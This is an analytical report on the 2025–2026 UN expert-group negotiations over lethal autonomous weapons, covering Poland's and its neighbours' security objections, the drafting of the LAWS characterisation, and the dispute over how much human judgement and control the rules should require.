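In January 2026 Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called Russia the largest threat to Europe's security, according to the Ministry of National Defence's *Deputy prime minister W. Kosiniak-Kamysz* (2026). About twenty Russian drones had entered Polish airspace in September 2025, and allied aircraft had shot several down. Polish ministers have used the Russian threat to justify rearming with landmines, and one could easily make a similar case for autonomous weapons.

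Poland borders Russia's Kaliningrad region, Belarus and Ukraine, and might have little time to build an arsenal once an attack began. Russia opposes a binding treaty and would probably stay outside one. Even if Russia joined, Poland would give up useful weapons without being able to check Russia's compliance. An inspector examining a drone might not be able to tell whether its software waits for a pilot's approval, and Russia could change that software quickly.

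Jamming adds a practical reason to oppose restrictions. A remotely piloted drone usually depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The pilot then loses the video feed and can no longer steer. An autonomous weapon can operate without a constant link, which is part of its military appeal, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Autonomy also means a smaller army doesn't need a pilot for every drone.

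Leaving a treaty could take too long in a crisis. Article 9 of the CCW requires a state to give a year's notice before it leaves the convention or one of its protocols. If the state is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. A government that fears invasion therefore has to decide whether to leave during peacetime, before it knows which weapons it will need.

The jamming argument, however, mainly supports the case for drones that look for a new target after losing contact. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Software can also finish an attack on a target the pilot has already picked, without making the drone an autonomous weapon. Drones that look for new targets would still be useful, because a cable limits a drone's range and the original target may have moved.

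The CCW also gives states some protection against an enemy that has not joined a protocol. Under Article 7, a state bound by a protocol must apply it in a war toward other bound states, but toward an outside state only if that state accepts and applies it. On the usual reading, if Russia stayed out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, Poland would not have to follow the protocol's rules on use when fighting Russia, though it would still have to obey the general rules of war. Poland's objection is probably strongest against a ban on owning certain weapons, which would be harder to escape because it would apply before any war began.

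### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

Poland openly rejected a restriction on weapons when it left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had jointly recommended leaving. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, ten days before the Geneva session opened.

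Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said Poland could not stay in the treaty after Russia began invading its neighbours, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland quits Ottawa Convention, cites Russian threat* (2026). Deputy defence minister Paweł Zalewski told the Associated Press (2026) that Poland would use anti-personnel and anti-tank mines to defend its eastern border. He called mines one of the most important parts of the border's defences and pointed out that Russia had never joined the ban, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland gives itself free hand to use mines* (2026).

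The same reasoning could apply to autonomous weapons, but the landmine treaty is much broader than the December draft. It bans every anti-personnel mine "under any circumstances", even against an enemy that uses them, while the draft would ban only weapons and uses that already appear to be unlawful. A government could reject a total ban on a weapon it considers useful and still accept rules on how to use another one.

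### Finland, the Baltic states and Ukraine

Finland did just that.

| State | Landmine ban | 2024 vote on autonomous weapons | 2025 statement for negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Left on 20 February 2026 | Abstained | Did not join |
| Finland | Left on 10 January 2026 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Joined |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Left on 27 December 2025 | Abstained | Did not join |
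| Ukraine | Declared a suspension in July 2025 | Abstained | Did not join |

A government can fear Russia and still be willing to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Finland has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member and also left the landmine ban because of Russia, but it was ready to negotiate. On 2 March its delegate supported the draft's description of autonomous weapons as it stood. Norway, which also borders Russia, helped write the joint statement.

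Finland's example is limited because the joint statement did not commit it to a binding treaty. Finland may also have been comfortable with the draft because its restrictions are mild. It welcomed the word "identify", which several other supporters of negotiations feared would exclude too many weapons.

The Baltic states and Ukraine look much more like Poland. None of them spoke at the opening meeting in March, and their votes do not amount to a rejection of all rules. Ukraine has the most immediate reason for caution, since new limits could affect a war it is fighting. The landmine treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal during a war, so Ukraine declared a suspension instead. Several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow this. A government vulnerable to attack could reasonably conclude from this that it should be careful about what it signs.

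Not every state near the war in Ukraine that voted cautiously on autonomous weapons has left older treaties. Romania, which borders Ukraine, abstained in 2024 but has stayed in the landmine ban.

### Which rules would affect Polish weapons

Poland is buying Patriot air defences. The December draft would let these systems engage missiles automatically as long as people could anticipate and limit the effects. Norway's delegate said on 2 March that the measures on human control in Box III should not cause problems for current systems in which humans have set the target parameters in advance.

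Poland's drones would probably face few new limits either. In April 2026 deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk said that new Polish equipment should be tested at home and then on the battlefield in Ukraine. He named WB Electronics as a company already working with Ukraine, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Poland to test new weapons on Ukrainian front* (2026). The company makes the Warmate, a small drone that circles until its operator picks a target, then crashes into it. Used that way, it falls outside the draft. On 2 March Cuba proposed that the draft also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which might have included the Warmate.

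The draft would cover a version that searched for targets by itself. It would forbid launching that version where nobody could limit its effects, and would advise Poland to limit the types of target, the area and the time. Polish commanders could follow that advice fairly easily on a fortified border that civilians had left, but less easily in a town. They could still follow the advice on deactivation despite jamming, because a timer that destroys the drone could replace a radio signal.

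It is less clear whether restrictions on autonomous weapons would cover Poland's mines. Poland plans to make both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines at home. The day before it left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, it tested the Bluszcz, an unmanned vehicle that lays anti-tank mines, according to Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026). Such a vehicle does not itself select and attack a target, and the CCW already has separate rules on mines.

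Some proposals to strengthen the draft would affect Poland much more. In January, Human Rights Watch asked states to restore the deleted language on predictability and traceability, which also required a weapon's effects to be explainable. That requirement might be hard to meet for a drone whose developers cannot fully explain how its image-recognition software picks out trucks. The ICRC's proposed limit on use near civilians could also affect air defences over Warsaw.

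The restriction Poland would probably resist most is the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would rule out drones that hunt infantry, and Poland has just reclaimed the right to use anti-personnel mines.

Rules could also make Poland safer. In October 2025, Joanna Kulesza warned in a piece for the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, that unregulated autonomous weapons could cause unintended clashes in the region. A Russian drone that chose its own targets near the border could hit something on the Polish side even if no one in Moscow had decided to attack Poland. Kulesza advised Poland to review its own systems and help shape the international rules. A treaty would reduce the danger from Russian drones only if Russia followed it, but Poland could review its own systems without waiting for Russia.

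## Which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons

The draft's rules would affect a drone only if it counted as a LAWS. Box I describes which weapons count. Delegates call this description a "characterisation" rather than a "definition" because they expect later negotiators to change it.

The draft's rules apply only to weapons that fit its description, so governments that wanted strong rules generally wanted a broad description. Fitting the description doesn't in itself make a weapon illegal. Norway's delegate argued in August that narrowing the description later would be easier than widening it, according to the United Nations transcript. India and China worried more that the description might cover ordinary missiles.

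The December draft of the GGE on LAWS describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" and do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Under sub-paragraph A, a system still counts if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Under sub-paragraph B, it still counts if someone uses it in a way that kills nobody, for example to destroy an object. Sub-paragraph C allows states to modify the description later and possibly to exclude some types of system.

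The opening words limited the description to the scope of the CCW and to the "elements of an instrument". Russia wanted to delete the mention of an instrument because it seemed to prejudge the outcome of the talks, and those words were gone by the end of August.

### "Identify" and targets that people load in advance

Identifying a target means recognising what it is, selecting it means choosing it for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. Some delegations thought that selection did not always include identification, so In den Bosch had restored "identify" in December. The draft joins the verbs with "and", so a weapon must do all three by itself to count.

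Critics thought this would let owners argue that their weapons were not LAWS. For example, engineers might load a munition with the heat signature of a particular tank. The munition would then fly over a battlefield and attack whatever its sensor matched to that signature. Its owner could say that people had identified the target in advance and the machine had only looked for it. According to the United Nations transcript, Switzerland's delegate said on 2 March that including "identify" would exclude most, if not all, of the systems the talks were about. Ireland and Panama suggested "and/or" as a remedy.

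Pakistan's delegate showed how unclear the word was. It could mean engineers encoding a target profile, soldiers confirming a target as the law requires, or a sensor classifying an object just before the attack. Governments that chose different meanings would disagree about which weapons the text covered.

Canada's delegate defended the word, saying that identification lets forces verify a target, which helps them comply with the rule of distinction, and that nobody can meaningfully select an object without identifying it first. But if selection always involves identification, adding the word hardly changes the description. It matters mainly in the case the critics feared, when a government claims that people did the identifying.

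In den Bosch added sub-paragraph A, based on an ICRC suggestion, to block that claim. It mostly works, since a munition still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon when a commander sets its parameters by telling it to look for tanks. But sub-paragraph A mentions only the operator, which leaves a gap. Engineers who never operate the weapon may store radar signatures, thermal shapes or image libraries in it years before a commander launches it.

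Pakistan proposed adding "or profiles" after "parameter", which would cover more of what people load but still refer to the operator. Norway suggested dropping "operator" so that the sentence would apply to any human. Austria wanted to specify what people could set while the weapon still met the description: a list of potential targets, a generalised target profile and the system's operational parameters. Together, the Norwegian and Austrian changes would have closed the gap fairly well.

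Other governments thought sub-paragraph A already covered too much. Israel pointed out that a person who enters GPS coordinates to guide a missile is also setting parameters. China saw a contradiction. If setting parameters counts as human intervention, the main paragraph excludes the system but sub-paragraph A includes it again. Russia wanted to delete the sub-paragraph. It could accept the description with or without "identify", but thought that if the group started explaining that word, it would soon have to explain "select" and "engage" as well.

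India's contribution was probably the most useful. Its delegate distinguished between parameters that fix a target and parameters that set conditions. India wanted to exclude weapons whose target people have already fixed, leaving the software little to do except track it. It wanted to include weapons for which people have only set conditions and the software determines whether an object it comes across meets them. India offered no exact wording and asked for more clarity before it would agree to the sub-paragraph. The September report largely follows India's distinction.

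Later, on 31 August, South Africa proposed describing a LAWS as a system that can "positively identify" its target. Norway's delegate agreed that states should require this of any such weapon, but opposed including it in the description. If the description included it, a weapon too crude to identify anything reliably would fall outside the rules, even though that kind is the most worrying.

### "Lethal" and Russia's "manpower"

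The word "lethal" is in the expert group's name and mandate, but international humanitarian law has no category of "lethal" weapons. Austria and New Zealand wanted to delete the word from Box I for that reason. Brazil could accept it as long as it did not exclude weapons aimed at equipment.

Sub-paragraph B was In den Bosch's compromise. An earlier version of the rolling text had defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death. He dropped that definition and wrote that a weapon is not excluded from the description because it is used only to injure people or damage objects. India and China preferred the May 2025 text. Türkiye objected that if damage to objects was enough, "lethal" had no meaning and the description might cover many ordinary automated weapons.

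Türkiye's logic is sound, but the practical difference may be small. A munition that destroys a radar station can kill the people working inside it, and so can most weapons that attack vehicles or buildings. The word "lethal" excludes very few weapons if it refers to what a weapon can do, but many more if it refers to the intended target or to what happened in a particular attack.

Russia proposed tying lethality to the target by replacing the word "target" with "manpower", probably a translation of a Russian military term for enemy personnel. In den Bosch, surprised, asked the Russian delegate whether he really wanted the text to read "identify, select and engage manpower", and he said yes. Russia argued that lethality should appear in the description itself because it is part of the group's mandate, and that a weapon that attacks people is plainly lethal. It said sub-paragraph B would still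 cover damage to objects.

That reassurance is limited because sub-paragraph B applies only to a system that is already a LAWS. An anti-infantry drone sent against an empty truck would still count under the Russian wording, but a munition that can recognise only radars, or an air defence system that recognises only missiles, might never have counted. The ICRC believes that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, so the word "manpower" could have removed most existing autonomous weapons from the talks.

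The United States proposed a milder change, adding "with lethal force" after "engage a target". This change would have kept sub-paragraph B, so a weapon that could kill would still count even when it only destroyed equipment. Israel, Türkiye and South Korea supported the phrase or suggested very similar wording.

By August Russia had replaced "manpower" with new wording, under which the system would engage a target "causing death to a person". Norway's delegate replied that nobody would then know whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had fired.

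### Where the weapon ends and who operates it

An autonomous weapon can be made up of separate parts. For example, a radar might find a target, a computer in a truck might choose it, and a launcher in the next valley might fire. The phrase "functionally integrated" was meant to cover such arrangements, and Russia insisted that the description cover them. France also wanted to include systems whose parts are far apart.

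The American delegate thought the phrase could cover too much. Communication networks and GPS satellites help a weapon work, but few people would call a GPS satellite part of a lethal autonomous weapon. He proposed "integrated technological components" whose autonomous functions enable the system to act. Israel wanted to refer to a weapon's "integral" components, for much the same reason.

The American delegate objected to the phrase "human operator". He said that no treaty in this area of law uses it, that it is redundant, and that it implies some operators aren't human. He suggested "personnel operating the system" instead. The legal scholar Sari (2026) notes that the US defence department's own directive on autonomous weapons defines an operator as a person, which supports the delegate's claim of redundancy.

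Norway wanted to keep the word "human" because it thought the absence of a human set these weapons apart from others. Its delegate added that as AI improves, "operator" might one day mean something other than a person. To avoid the American objection, he proposed referring to "the human that operates the system". Both versions would have set the same requirement for the machine.

The United States and Russia both wanted to delete "in the execution of these tasks". The United States thought the words excluded systems in which autonomy starts the process of finding and attacking a target, rather than only carrying out tasks that an operator has ordered. Russia found them superfluous and confusing. Russia also refused to bring back "once activated", because the phrase raised the questions of who would activate the system, how and when. The wording that South Africa read out on 31 August contained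 neither phrase.

### "By their design or intended use"

The December draft classifies a system by what it "can" do. The United States wanted to classify it by what its autonomous functions enable it to do "by their design or intended use". The US delegate pointed out that the CCW's protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers all refer to design. "Intended use" would cover weapons that were not designed to be autonomous but that someone planned to use that way. Israel's version, "is designed to", was narrower because it left out intended use.

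A test based on design avoids covering weapons because of some unlikely misuse, but it gives too much weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose. Protocol III covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so it leaves out white phosphorus shells that armies use mainly to make smoke, although white phosphorus causes terrible burns. India, which also liked "designed to", said in August that the problem was the word "primarily". Earlier at that meeting, In den Bosch had said he was hesitant about "designed to" and had joked that he was not fond of the protocol it came from.

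Norway said that a weapon's design purpose would be hard to prove. Most weapons are not designed for anything as specific as killing people. They are built to explode or strike with force, and their users choose the purpose. A government could also describe an autonomous drone as a surveillance aircraft with an emergency attack function. The American phrase partly addresses this by including "intended use", but intentions are even harder for outsiders to check than designs.

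### Five weapons under two descriptions

The American delegation also wanted to replace sub-paragraph A, whose double negative it found hard to follow. Its version would cover systems whose software, once activated, can process sensor data to find targets in the surroundings, decide whether to attack them and begin the attack. It would exclude any system where "the personnel planning and conducting the attack select the targets".

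After a warship's crew chooses an enemy ship and fires a homing missile at it, the missile switches on its seeker near the ship's expected position, finds the ship and steers into it. The American delegate acknowledged that homing munitions can identify, select and engage a target once activated, which is almost exactly the test in the December text. He wanted to exclude them because the user knows and chooses the target. India feared that the December text would include them. France supported the text on the understanding that a weapon was not autonomous enough to count if a human had selected its target. It is therefore unclear whether the December text covers homing missiles.

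A ship's close-in defence gun is easier to classify. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile by radar, identifies it as a threat and fires without waiting for the crew, who would have only seconds to react. It fits the December description, and the United States expressly counts such guns as LAWS. "With lethal force" is an odd phrase for a gun that shoots at missiles, but the US delegation evidently did not think it excluded them.

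A radar-hunting loitering munition circles over an area until it detects a signal matching one in its memory, then dives at the source. It counts under the December draft, although its owner might exploit the gap in sub-paragraph A if engineers rather than the operator had loaded the signals. Under the American version, it makes no difference who loaded them, but a commander who orders an attack on "all radars in this valley" might exploit that version by claiming to have selected the targets.

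Some drones lock on to a truck that the pilot has picked on a video screen and can finish the attack after jamming cuts the link. If the software can only follow the chosen truck, a human has selected the target, so the drone is not a lethal autonomous weapon under the December test. Its status is less certain if it also has a mode in which it searches for trucks by itself, because the test is based on what the system "can" do. The American exclusion would exempt it for that attack because the pilot chose the target, whatever other modes the drone had.

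Software that only recommends targets doesn't engage anything, so it falls outside both descriptions. That includes any such software that American and Israeli planners used in the war against Iran, which began two days before the session. The software could fall within the descriptions if someone connected it to a launcher that fired on its recommendations automatically.

| Weapon | December draft | American proposal |
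|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Unclear | Does not count |
| Ship's close-in defence gun | Counts | Counts |
| Loitering munition hunting radars | Counts, with a possible gap for preloaded signals | Counts, unless choosing a type of target is enough to exclude it |
| Drone locked on to its pilot's target | Does not count if it can only follow that target, otherwise unclear | Does not count |
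| Software that only recommends targets | Does not count | Does not count |

The two descriptions mostly disagree about weapons that attack something a human has already chosen. The choice between "target" and Russia's term "manpower" mattered more for the gun and the radar-hunting weapon, because "manpower" might have excluded both weapons.

### From Box I to paragraph 25

In den Bosch took up the idea of an exclusion during the March session. By the time the group met again on 31 August, Box I had become paragraph 25 and sub-paragraph A had two parts. A system still counted if a human had designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning, ordering or carrying out an attack had determined the specific target or group of targets.

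This settled much of the March dispute over "identify". The reference to design and programming covers engineers as well as operators, which was Pakistan's main concern. The exclusion leaves out the homing missile that had troubled India. Norway's delegate accepted the new version to reach agreement, but called it "a marked step back" because a weapon might search for its chosen target over a wide area for a long time.

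The word "group" caused a new problem because, as Pakistan's delegate pointed out, soldiers usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "all tanks in this district" was a group, a commander could choose it and let the weapon decide which tanks to hit, and the weapon would no longer count as a LAWS. The ICRC gave a similar example and wanted the text to say "group of specific targets". In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets" because the ICRC's version would treat each member as a separate target and make the word "group" pointless. Russia could accept his wording but not the ICRC's.

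According to the United Nations transcript, Norway said the next morning that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group, even if nobody had singled out each tank. It said three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, because they have nothing in common except being enemy fighters.

In den Bosch formally stated his own interpretation of "specific group" on 4 September, a few hours before the delegates adopted their report. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category or class of objects and the system decides which ones to attack, it still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. This interpretation gives Pakistan and the ICRC most of what they wanted. The radar-hunting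 weapon still counts, even if a commander has ordered it to attack every radar in the valley.

He did not say how long a weapon may search for a target that people have chosen, an issue Brazil had raised on 31 August. A conventional fire-and-forget missile flies for a short time, so its crew has a fair idea of what it will find. A munition that looks for a particular truck for two days may reach it when it is parked outside a school. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if personnel had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack.

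In den Bosch proposed the wording "the moment of engagement" that afternoon, and several delegations found it unworkable. China's delegate said that since the First World War armies have had weapons that the target sets off, and that nobody can know in advance when they will explode. Requiring an exact moment would classify many of these old weapons as LAWS. Singapore objected that an operator can only anticipate the circumstances of an attack, not determine them, because the weather may change or the enemy may move. It suggested that personnel should take the "anticipated circumstances" into account. The understandings recorded on 4 September contain no time limit, so Brazil's two-day search seems to remain a problem for later negotiators.

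The United States and Israel lost the argument about design, because paragraph 25 describes a system by what it "is capable of" doing. In den Bosch recorded that the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function don't matter, and that the group had considered proposals to include such criteria but hadn't adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't keep a weapon out of the description by calling its attack mode secondary.

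Neither side clearly won on lethality. In den Bosch's proposal of 31 August included the American phrase "with lethal force", which Israel, Japan and Greece supported. Germany could accept it if sub-paragraph B stayed. Belgium wanted the phrase removed because it feared that it would exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed not to kill, but could accept Switzerland's suggestion of "with force" as a compromise. In den Bosch later recorded that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement", and that the main paragraph and sub-paragraph B form a single package. A weapon that can kill therefore still counts when it only damages a truck. This rules out Russia's attempts to limit the description to weapons that target people or to attacks that kill them. It is less clear whether a system that disables electronics but can't kill anyone would count.

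He proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with wording about components that "operate together". Denmark, Norway and South Africa welcomed the change, and Israel called it a positive step. It should cover a weapon whose radar, computer and launcher are in separate places, as Russia wanted. It does less to answer the American question about satellites, because a GPS satellite arguably also operates together with a weapon. The dispute over "human operator" was easier to settle. The United States suggested "human being", and China, Denmark and Norway had no objection.

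Sub-paragraph C leaves all of this open to revision. By August it allowed states to add types of system as well as exclude them, as the United States had requested in March. Türkiye, the only delegation to speak after In den Bosch recorded his understandings, did not challenge them but said it regarded the paragraph as purely descriptive. A government that disliked his reading of "specific group" could still argue later that it had agreed only to the paragraph itself. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of an international law journal, reasonably questions the consensus in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?"

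The drone with two modes can find and attack trucks by itself, so it meets the main test. When a pilot picks the truck, the exclusion appears to apply, and the drone doesn't count as a lethal autonomous weapon for that attack. A commander can apply this distinction because they know how the drone will be used that day. A lawyer reviewing the drone before the army buys it doesn't know how it will be used, and would be wise to treat it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

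## How much human control the rules should require

Most of the argument over weapons that count as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is about what people must do when they use them. Under paragraph 6 of Box III in the December 2025 text from the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, complying with international law, and international humanitarian law in particular, requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Paragraph 7 lists five measures through which states "should" provide it.

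Judgement here means deciding whether an attack would be lawful, and control means making the weapon act on that decision. A commander who concludes that an attack on a road is lawful only until the nearby market opens has exercised judgement. A timer that shuts the weapon down before then is a form of control. Norway's delegate explained early in the final session why the rules need both, according to the United Nations transcript. He said somebody must apply the law to the facts and then be able to direct and limit the weapon so that it stays in line with that decision.

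Sri Lanka's delegate said that weighing civilian harm or recognising a surrender takes reasoning that machines cannot perform. That argument could weaken as software improves. Panama's delegate said that human control is needed to work out who is legally responsible for a war crime. Because a machine can't stand trial, however well it performs, better software would not weaken this argument.

### The five measures

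Under paragraph 7, states should:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethics;
- ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
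- ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects", to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

The ICRC's delegate pointed out in the final session that the measures set no maximum area or time, and said they reflect what armies already do with existing weapons. This makes them easy to accept but also easy to satisfy formally. For example, a commander who restricts a search to one province for one month has limited both the area and the time. How much such limits achieve depends on how well the commander can then foresee what the weapon will hit.

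### A loitering munition sent after tanks

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy tanks from retreating along a valley road, and has a munition that circles over an area and dives at whatever matches its target profile. The commander limits the munition to one model of tank, four kilometres of road through open fields, twenty minutes and one attack. Footage just taken by a reconnaissance drone shows no civilians on the road. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in twenty minutes, so by checking the roads within that distance the commander can learn about nearly every vehicle that could arrive during the search. The munition will very probably either hit a tank or hit nothing.

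If the commander allows eight hours instead, the same car could arrive from 320 kilometres away. The munition and its profile are the same, but the footage of the road is out of date for most of the mission. By the sixth hour, families may be driving among the tanks, or a crew may have stopped to surrender.

Suppose the search again lasts twenty minutes but covers a circle with a radius of 20 kilometres. Nobody can check that area, about 1,250 square kilometres, as thoroughly as a short stretch of road. It may contain tanks from the commander's own side, or an old tank kept as a village war memorial, which might match the profile quite well.

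With a broader profile, such as any tracked armoured vehicle, the commander still knows where and when the munition will strike but knows less about what it will strike. Some armies use tracked armoured carriers as ambulances, which the law protects, and a heat sensor can't detect the red cross on the side.

A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the number of attacks matters when a commander launches several on the same order. If each munition has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the wrong object, the chance of at least one wrong strike among ten is about 40 per cent, provided the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because if one munition mistakes a combine harvester for a target, the rest are likely to do the same. The commander might therefore get ten correct strikes or ten wrong ones. Limiting the number lets somebody look at the first result before authorising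 more, which is why Norway wanted to keep that limit.

Self-modification can invalidate all of these predictions. If the software is allowed to extend the search when it finds nothing, or to add fuel trucks to its target profile after detecting them travelling with tanks, the munition could then fly a different mission from the one the commander predicted. The draft would stop only "significant" changes, and an engineer and a villager might disagree about whether extending the search by two kilometres is significant.

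The ability to deactivate the munition doesn't improve the commander's forecast at launch, but it matters a great deal if the forecast is wrong. An operator who sees a bus approaching can call the munition off if the radio link works. A timer that deactivates the munition works even when the link is jammed, but it can't react to the bus.

The perimeter overlaps with the limit on area, but it would add protection if it were a hard boundary. Without one, a munition that detects a tank at the edge of its search area might follow it into the next village.

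The limits can also make up for one another. A commander hunting warships in an empty sea could allow a much larger area than one hunting tanks near a town, and still foresee the result. This is the best argument for "context-appropriate", since any fixed number of kilometres would be too strict at sea or too loose on land. But Sri Lanka's delegate argued that armies could invoke the operational context to lower the standard whenever the fighting became difficult. Sri Lanka therefore wanted the core limits to be mandatory everywhere.

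### Four names for the human role

Delegations and campaigners have used at least four phrases to describe the human role the rules should require. None has an agreed definition, so the table gives the most likely meaning of each.

| Term | Main demand | What it might permit |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | People have real control over the weapon, beyond a formal role | Autonomous attacks within tight limits, with the least freedom of the four |
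| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December draft) | People judge and control, to a degree that varies | Very light control where little can go wrong, such as automatic fire at missiles over open sea |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" (United States, March) | People act honestly and carefully | A weapon that nobody can restrain after launch, if the commander took care beforehand |
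| "Control and human judgment" (September) | People judge, and some form of control exists | Control by software or built-in limits, without a person exercising it |

Supporters of strict rules had already made a concession before March. In the final session, Belgium's delegate recalled that many delegations, including Belgium's, had started from "meaningful human control" and accepted "human judgment and control" as a compromise. Stop Killer Robots still used the older phrase in its March statements. The word "meaningful" sets a standard for the quality of control, and an officer who presses a button without knowing what the weapon will do would not meet that standard.

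The other phrases deal less directly with an officer who has a role but hardly performs it. An article from the Lieber Institute gives the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each proposal, and the system reportedly had a 10 per cent error rate. Lavender is a decision-support system, so the draft would not cover it. But the reports suggest how little "human judgement" can amount to when a machine produces targets faster than people can examine them.

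According to the same article, the United States objects to "meaningful human control" on the grounds that a rigid standard could force operators to steer weapons by hand and slow the response to fast-moving threats. That would be a serious drawback, but most supporters of human control weren't asking for constant steering. Norway's delegate said the July draft made clear that human judgement and control does not necessarily mean constant direct control. Sri Lanka's call for real-time control came closer to what the United States feared.

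The American phrase from March sets a standard for the commander's conduct. It requires honesty ("good faith") and diligence ("care"), so a lazy commander would fail to meet it. But a diligent commander could still launch a munition that no one could limit or recall. Pakistan's delegate made this objection in the final session, distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. He argued that if care were enough, a diligent commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". Even with the American phrase, other parts of the draft would still have forbidden the launch if nobody could anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires.

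### Why the order of three words mattered

In den Bosch's proposal in the final session reversed the order of the draft's phrase to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modified "control".

Israel's delegate welcomed it. He said that the single concept of "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control over the weapon's operation, while people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom's delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need, and that another part is the governance rules it sets years before an attack.

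Pakistan's delegate replied that people take all the control measures, from setting the area to deactivating the weapon. If the text called only judgement "human", somebody might conclude that a machine could control itself. Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return for its human users, but that with autonomous weapons "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system" could abort an attack at any point. Such an abort function would be useful, but an army might well count it as control even though no human was involved, so Pakistan's worry was realistic.

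China, the African states, Mexico and Pakistan supported going back to the original order, but they did not all want the same treaty. China's delegate called human control the core of the provision and described judgement as part of it. Although China supported the stronger phrase, it did not necessarily want stronger rules, since it also asked to remove several specific limits from the list of measures.

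Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, asked states to link "human" to both words. Several governments that shared this preference, including Canada, Denmark and Norway, were willing to accept the new word order if other sentences made the human role clear, and the dispute then moved to those sentences.

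### Words that IHL does not contain

According to the Lieber Institute, the United States argued in March 2025 and again in March 2026 that existing IHL does not require human control. Israel has said the same, and Australia's delegate called control and human judgment a means of complying with IHL rather than a separate obligation. The objection is sound as a point about wording, because the rules on targeting refer to distinction, proportionality and precautions, not to "human control".

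Varella reported that in March Pakistan conceded the point about wording but said it didn't matter, because the safeguards have to meet this century's challenges. A group drafting elements of a new instrument can propose new terms. But Pakistan's reply won't persuade a government that sees no need for new law, and the expert group needed that government's consent.

The ICRC's delegate gave a different answer, based on existing law. The delegate accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, because its rules oblige them to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Denmark's delegate similarly said that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but that using an autonomous weapon in compliance with its existing rules always requires some human involvement.

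This seems to be the strongest version of the case for human control, and the American position in September was closer to it than the slogans suggest. The American delegate said that the IHL rules on attacks always require three measures: a responsible chain of command through which people apply the rules, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. He objected to wording that said people "can" limit the effects, because in his view they must do so where the rules require it. According to Pakistan's delegate, the United States had also proposed that people give effect to their judgments through "direct or indirect control". In March it had refused the term "human control".

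The remaining disagreement was about the weapon's capabilities after launch. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and Norway's delegate said this can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change. A judgement made before launch might not be enough for the munition on its eight-hour search. Existing law can't require every weapon to be recallable, because armies lawfully fire artillery shells every day and nobody can recall them. What the law requires is less clear when a weapon stays in the air for hours and its makers could have included a way to stop it.

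### How paragraph 36 changed

Paragraph 36 of the July draft of the group's report had covered the human role and listed four measures. The separate measure on a perimeter had been removed, along with the restriction on types of object that the ICRC wanted restored.

In den Bosch's proposal in the final session spread this material over paragraphs 36 to 38. Paragraph 36 now allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that the use would comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate objected to "provided they determine" because a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making an honest determination before launch, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. The determination would replace control instead of being the reason for it. Israel, by contrast, disliked the same words because they might require a human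 determination for each use.

Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate replied that in air defence, a threat may be seconds away and no human could intervene meaningfully. Finland wanted to delete the phrase for a similar reason. Norway's delegate told Singapore that he took the phrase to mean only that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. He offered wording that mentioned reassessment when circumstances change and ruled out any requirement for constant direct control. Norway's wording addresses Singapore's concern well, since nobody has time to make a new judgement in the last three seconds before a missile hits a ship.

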